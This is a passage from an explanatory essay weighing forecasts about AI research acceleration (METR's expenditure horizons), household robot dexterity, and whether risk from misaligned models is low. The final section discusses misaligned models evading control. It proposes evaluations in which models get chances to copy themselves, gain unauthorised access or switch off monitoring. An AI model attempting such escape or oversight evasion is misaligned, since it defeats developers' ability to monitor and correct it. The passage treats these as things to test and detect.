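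Agents find some improvements cheaply but soon stop finding new ones. METR therefore looked for the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain, and called it the agent's expenditure horizon. An agent achieves more than a person for the same money below that budget, and less above it. For example, an agent that makes the training 1% faster and then gets stuck has a horizon of about $2,500, however much more anyone spends on it.

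The horizons in the test ranged from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no gains when it measured them again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR called the overall gains "still modest". The test covers one small problem and agents working alone. People working with AI might do much better, and companies now have stronger models.

The rival explanations imply different outcomes. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas. If nostalgebraist is right, neither company should speed up a second time without another big change in training. If AI research is driving the acceleration, several companies should keep speeding up, and expenditure horizons should grow until hiring people is no longer better value at any budget. METR says that if this happened across the most advanced AI research,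 that research would count as automated under many definitions.

AI probably already speeds up research at the leading companies. The prediction of a much sharper acceleration in 2027 extrapolates from a few months of data from a few companies, and past predictions based on such short series have often been too early. But nobody has identified a barrier that would stop it, so sceptics who are confident it won't happen are also claiming too much.

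### Do useful household robots need a scientific advance?

Robots already clean millions of floors, so this claim must be about machines that can do many household jobs. Brooks made the sceptical case in 2025 and repeated it on 1 January 2026: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He also thinks walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to be near people unless engineers develop new kinds of mechanical system.

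Brooks combines an outside view of how slowly hardware spreads with detailed knowledge of robots, the combination that Luu's review favours. His earlier doubts about household robots have held up so far. But he has a commercial interest, as section 8 explains, and one person's good run of forecasts is limited evidence.

The new forecast is also hard to reconcile with his old one. In 2018 he expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available between 2030 and 2040. He now expects robot hands to remain pathetic beyond 2036. Both forecasts can be right only if dexterous hands arrive in the last few years of that period, or if the "dexterous" hands people can buy are still far worse than human ones. He could remove the doubt by naming tasks, such as buttoning a child's coat or finding keys in a full bag, and a success rate that would prove him wrong.

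Among the enthusiasts, the chief executive cited in section 8 expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. That forecast is about sales and doesn't address Brooks's argument about hands. Enthusiasts have a better argument from the history of machine translation. More data and computing, with better network designs, turned out to be enough for translation, which sceptics had thought needed a theory of meaning. Robots might improve in the same way if companies could collect enough recordings of people handling things.

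But nobody yet has records of force and touch to match the text that language models learned from (section 8). One test is whether robots complete a larger share of chores in homes they have never seen, without a remote operator, as companies add such data. If that share rose steadily with existing hands and training methods, it would count against Brooks's argument long before 2036. If it stayed low despite much more data, and rose only after someone invented a new sensor or kind of hand, he would be right about the need for an advance.

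Until such a series exists, Brooks has the stronger case. The success of language models is a reason to take the other possibility seriously, but it is not a basis for predicting when it might happen.

### Is the risk from misaligned models low?

A misaligned model pursues something its developers did not intend. Anyone who says the risk from such a model is low has to specify the harm and the period. A 1% chance is low for an agent deleting a file this week, but not for human extinction this century.

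The sceptics in the 2023 project reasoned from an outside view and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12% (section 10). Mowshowitz reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by considering what a far more capable and badly controlled system could do. In his article on METR's assessment, he writes that if AI automates its own research this quickly, everyone will probably die, though things might still go well.

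The companies' own scientists do not sound sure that the risk is low. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "our uncertainties about alignment" are a reason to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. His counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits and not pass each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Both men have an interest in appearing responsible, but their caution carries some weight because it conflicts with their interest in continuing to build stronger models.

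People can call the risk low for two different reasons. One is that current models are not capable enough to do enormous harm. That may be true, but it argues from what models fail at today, and it could quickly stop applying if AI research speeds up. The other is that developers can make models behave well, or catch them when they don't. This could still hold as models become more capable, but the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 are evidence against it.

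None of the 55 claims in the tally is about danger, so it can't show which side to trust on that subject. Tests can still answer more immediate questions. Investigators could give a model realistic opportunities to copy itself, gain access it wasn't given or switch off its monitoring, and have a separate team check how often the developer notices. If stronger models tried less often and developers caught nearly every attempt, that would be good reason to think the risk is manageable. If attempts became more common or harder to detect, anyone still calling the risk low would need a better argument than the absence of a disaster so far.
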